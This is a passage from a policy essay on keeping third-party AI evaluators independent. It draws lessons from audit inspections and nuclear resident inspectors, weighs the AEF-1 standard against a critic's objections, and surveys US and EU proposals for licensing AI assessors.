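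The evidence for inspection is stronger. Some countries refused to let the American board inspect their auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that refused may differ in other ways, but the two groups looked similar before inspections began, which makes the result fairly convincing.

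If the lesson carries over, an AI assessor's rules on staff moves would do less good than someone who can open its files and redo part of its work. This also fits the pollution audits in Gujarat, where repeat measurements were part of the reform that made auditors honest. Rules on ties cost less than such checks and help with appearances, so there is no reason to choose between the two.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

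Embedded evaluators are more like resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants than like auditors, who visit their clients. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. They work at one plant every day and usually get to know its staff well. To keep them from becoming too close, the Commission has long limited an inspector's stay at one site, generally to seven years.

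Federal rules give resident inspectors the access that Amodei and Altman promised evaluators. A plant's owner must let inspectors in immediately, give them the same access as regular employees, and provide a rent-free office. The rules also forbid plant staff to warn each other that an inspector is coming. An embedded evaluator at a lab has no comparable right to arrive unannounced, and Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved beforehand.

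Inspectors with this access are easy to rotate because the right belongs to the Commission, so a new inspector has the same powers on the first day as the old one had after seven years. METR would lose more by rotating its six-person team at Anthropic, because its members rely on the lab's goodwill and have to learn systems that change every few months. METR could probably manage a limit of two or three years per person, with staggered changes.

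The seven-year limit applies at every American plant, so there is no obvious comparison group that would show how much it helps. Its reach is also limited, because it didn't apply to staff at the Commission's headquarters. In autumn 2001, the Commission suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but officials at headquarters let it keep running past the date when staff had wanted it to shut down for an inspection. The Commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to reduce the cost to the owner had largely driven this decision. In March 2002, workers at the plant found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

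### What AEF-1 and the Forum's letter require

AI assessors have written their own rules, mainly the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. According to Dave and colleagues, the Forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and a Princeton evaluation project, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. Much of AEF-1 concerns working conditions, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* lists as enough access, computing power and time, and the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods and present its results. The Forum's open letter of September 2026 covers only embedded evaluators and is stricter than AEF-1 in places.

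AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, so a firm owned by OpenAI could not be embedded at Anthropic. The letter also rules out other significant business with these companies, and Accenture fails that condition.

The letter bars any "payment or other reward" that depends on the findings. This would cover a job promised in return for a favorable report, but not one the evaluator only hopes to get.

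*Recusal.* The letter asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts but doesn't mention taking anyone off an assessment. AEF-1 requires each evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it, so recusal depends heavily on that policy. Transluce recuses anyone who works for the developer under evaluation or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. Apollo Research recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest. Neither published rule automatically removes someone who is discussing a job with the developer, although Transluce requires staff to report potential conflicts and can recuse people for other reasons.

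AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Evaluators also complete a checklist about specific ties, such as whether a competitor owns shares in the evaluator, and publish their answers.

### Testing the standard against its critic

Bak-Coleman's December 2026 critique argues that these rules are full of loopholes, and quotes enough of the standard to check most of the objections.

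| Objection | What AEF-1 covers | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| It misses recent jobs and past consulting | People who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor | Yes, for the checklist |
| It misses job offers | The same question | Yes, for the checklist |
| It allows control by a competitor | Control by the evaluated company, and disclosure of a competitor's shares | Yes |
| It misses relatives and friends | Shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant | Partly |
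| It can't address the hope of future access | The conditions of one evaluation | Yes, but no disclosure rule could |

The clearest objection concerns recent employment. An evaluator who left OpenAI on Friday and starts assessing it on Monday can truthfully answer no to the checklist's question. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the researcher's recent job.

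According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate, but the checklist missed the conflict. Bak-Coleman's evidence is a link to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks. That candour is creditable, but a standard exists partly for evaluators who are less candid. Disclosure also doesn't settle whether the person should have stayed on the assessment.

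These gaps are narrower than they look, because the general duty to disclose could cover recent jobs and job talks, which are plainly potential conflicts. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific prompt on the checklist covers them. Specific questions still matter, because people who think of themselves as honest may not recognize a friendly chat about a job as a conflict until they are asked about it. The Forum could fix this by also asking whether anyone on the team has worked for, consulted for or discussed a job with the company or its rivals in the past four years. Many evaluators in such a small field would have to answer yes, which is fine as long as the answer leads to disclosure and only sometimes to recusal.

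The rule on control would let a firm that OpenAI controlled assess Anthropic, as long as the firm disclosed OpenAI's shares. Bak-Coleman compares this with American heart specialists' rules for writing treatment guidelines, which treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant and bar anyone with such a tie from voting. The Goodfire example is less persuasive, because nothing suggests that Anthropic's tiny stake gave it control.

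The checklist covers the people whose money an evaluator is likely to share. A brother or close friend with $10 million in Anthropic shares would fall under only the general duty. Extending the question to parents, children and siblings would be easy, but covering friends strictly would mostly produce long lists or dishonest answers. METR's general statement about social ties is perhaps the best that disclosure can do, though it would be more useful if METR also said how many people on each assessment had such ties.

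The objection about future access is the most important, and better wording wouldn't answer it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be assessed against it. The paper counts an evaluator as independent only if it can also keep working across new model releases and test a system aggressively without risking its access. The Forum's letter comes closer to answering the objection, because it calls for protection from retaliation over unflattering findings. But it names only protections against lawsuits and loss of funding, and a lab can do as much harm by not inviting the evaluator back.

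Nobody outside the evaluator has to check an AEF-1 form, and the letter isn't binding because its signatories signed in a personal capacity. The AI Evaluator Forum says in the letter that such conditions should be codified and enforced. That should be done by governments or by an oversight body that the labs can't ignore.

### Who would license the assessors

American legislators have started writing laws about "independent verification organisations", licensed bodies that would assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues list the measures so far, which differ mostly in whether labs must use a licensed assessor and who grants the licence.

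| Measure | Status | Must labs be assessed? | Who decides which assessors qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Law, May 2026, a pilot | No general duty | The state, which can pick up to five |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer picks a qualified auditor |
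| Ohio, HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | No | The state, through a voluntary licence |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Assessment of frontier models for catastrophic risk | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Yes, every six months | The Commerce Department |

California and Illinois have each passed half of a workable system. California will require assessors to demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods to be designated, and its agency could presumably withdraw the designation from any that broke the rules. But labs don't have to hire a designated assessor, so an assessor could avoid the rules by not applying for designation. Illinois makes audits compulsory but lets labs choose the auditor, so if a lab picked one that was too friendly, the state would have to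 object afterwards.

A second California law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which will at least give the state a list of who is doing the work. Virginia has only asked a commission to study whether licensed assessors would be useful.

The FRONTIER AI Act would both require assessments and have the Commerce Department license the assessors. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though the new Congress could take it up again. It is vulnerable to political pressure, which the White House has already put on the department's own AI testing centre. The department could use its power to withdraw licences against an assessor whose findings embarrassed an ally of the president.

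Brundage and colleagues propose putting more distance between the government and the assessors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would write the standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, so that a lab can't shop around for an auditor who accepts easier ones. This seems the most promising of the American ideas, because the evidence for inspections is much better than the evidence for rotation or bans on other services. But the body would have to reopen past assessments, not only collect policies.

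Kalkar and colleagues propose that the public or nonprofit body that qualifies assessors also keep checking them afterwards. They want assessors to cover companies that use AI, for example to screen job applicants, as well as the labs that build it. A wider range of customers would make assessors less dependent on frontier labs and give their staff other places to work, but someone good at checking hiring software may not be able to judge a frontier model.

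The European Union has stronger powers than any American state. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint outside experts, who must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access. For routine work, the labs mostly choose their own external evaluators, and the Commission is still working out what to expect of them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

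AEF-1 can't stop assessors from depending on the lab to invite them back, but an assessor that the Commission appoints doesn't need that invitation. The Commission would still have to find experts who can judge a frontier model and have no ties to any provider, and it would be recruiting from the same small community as METR and the labs.
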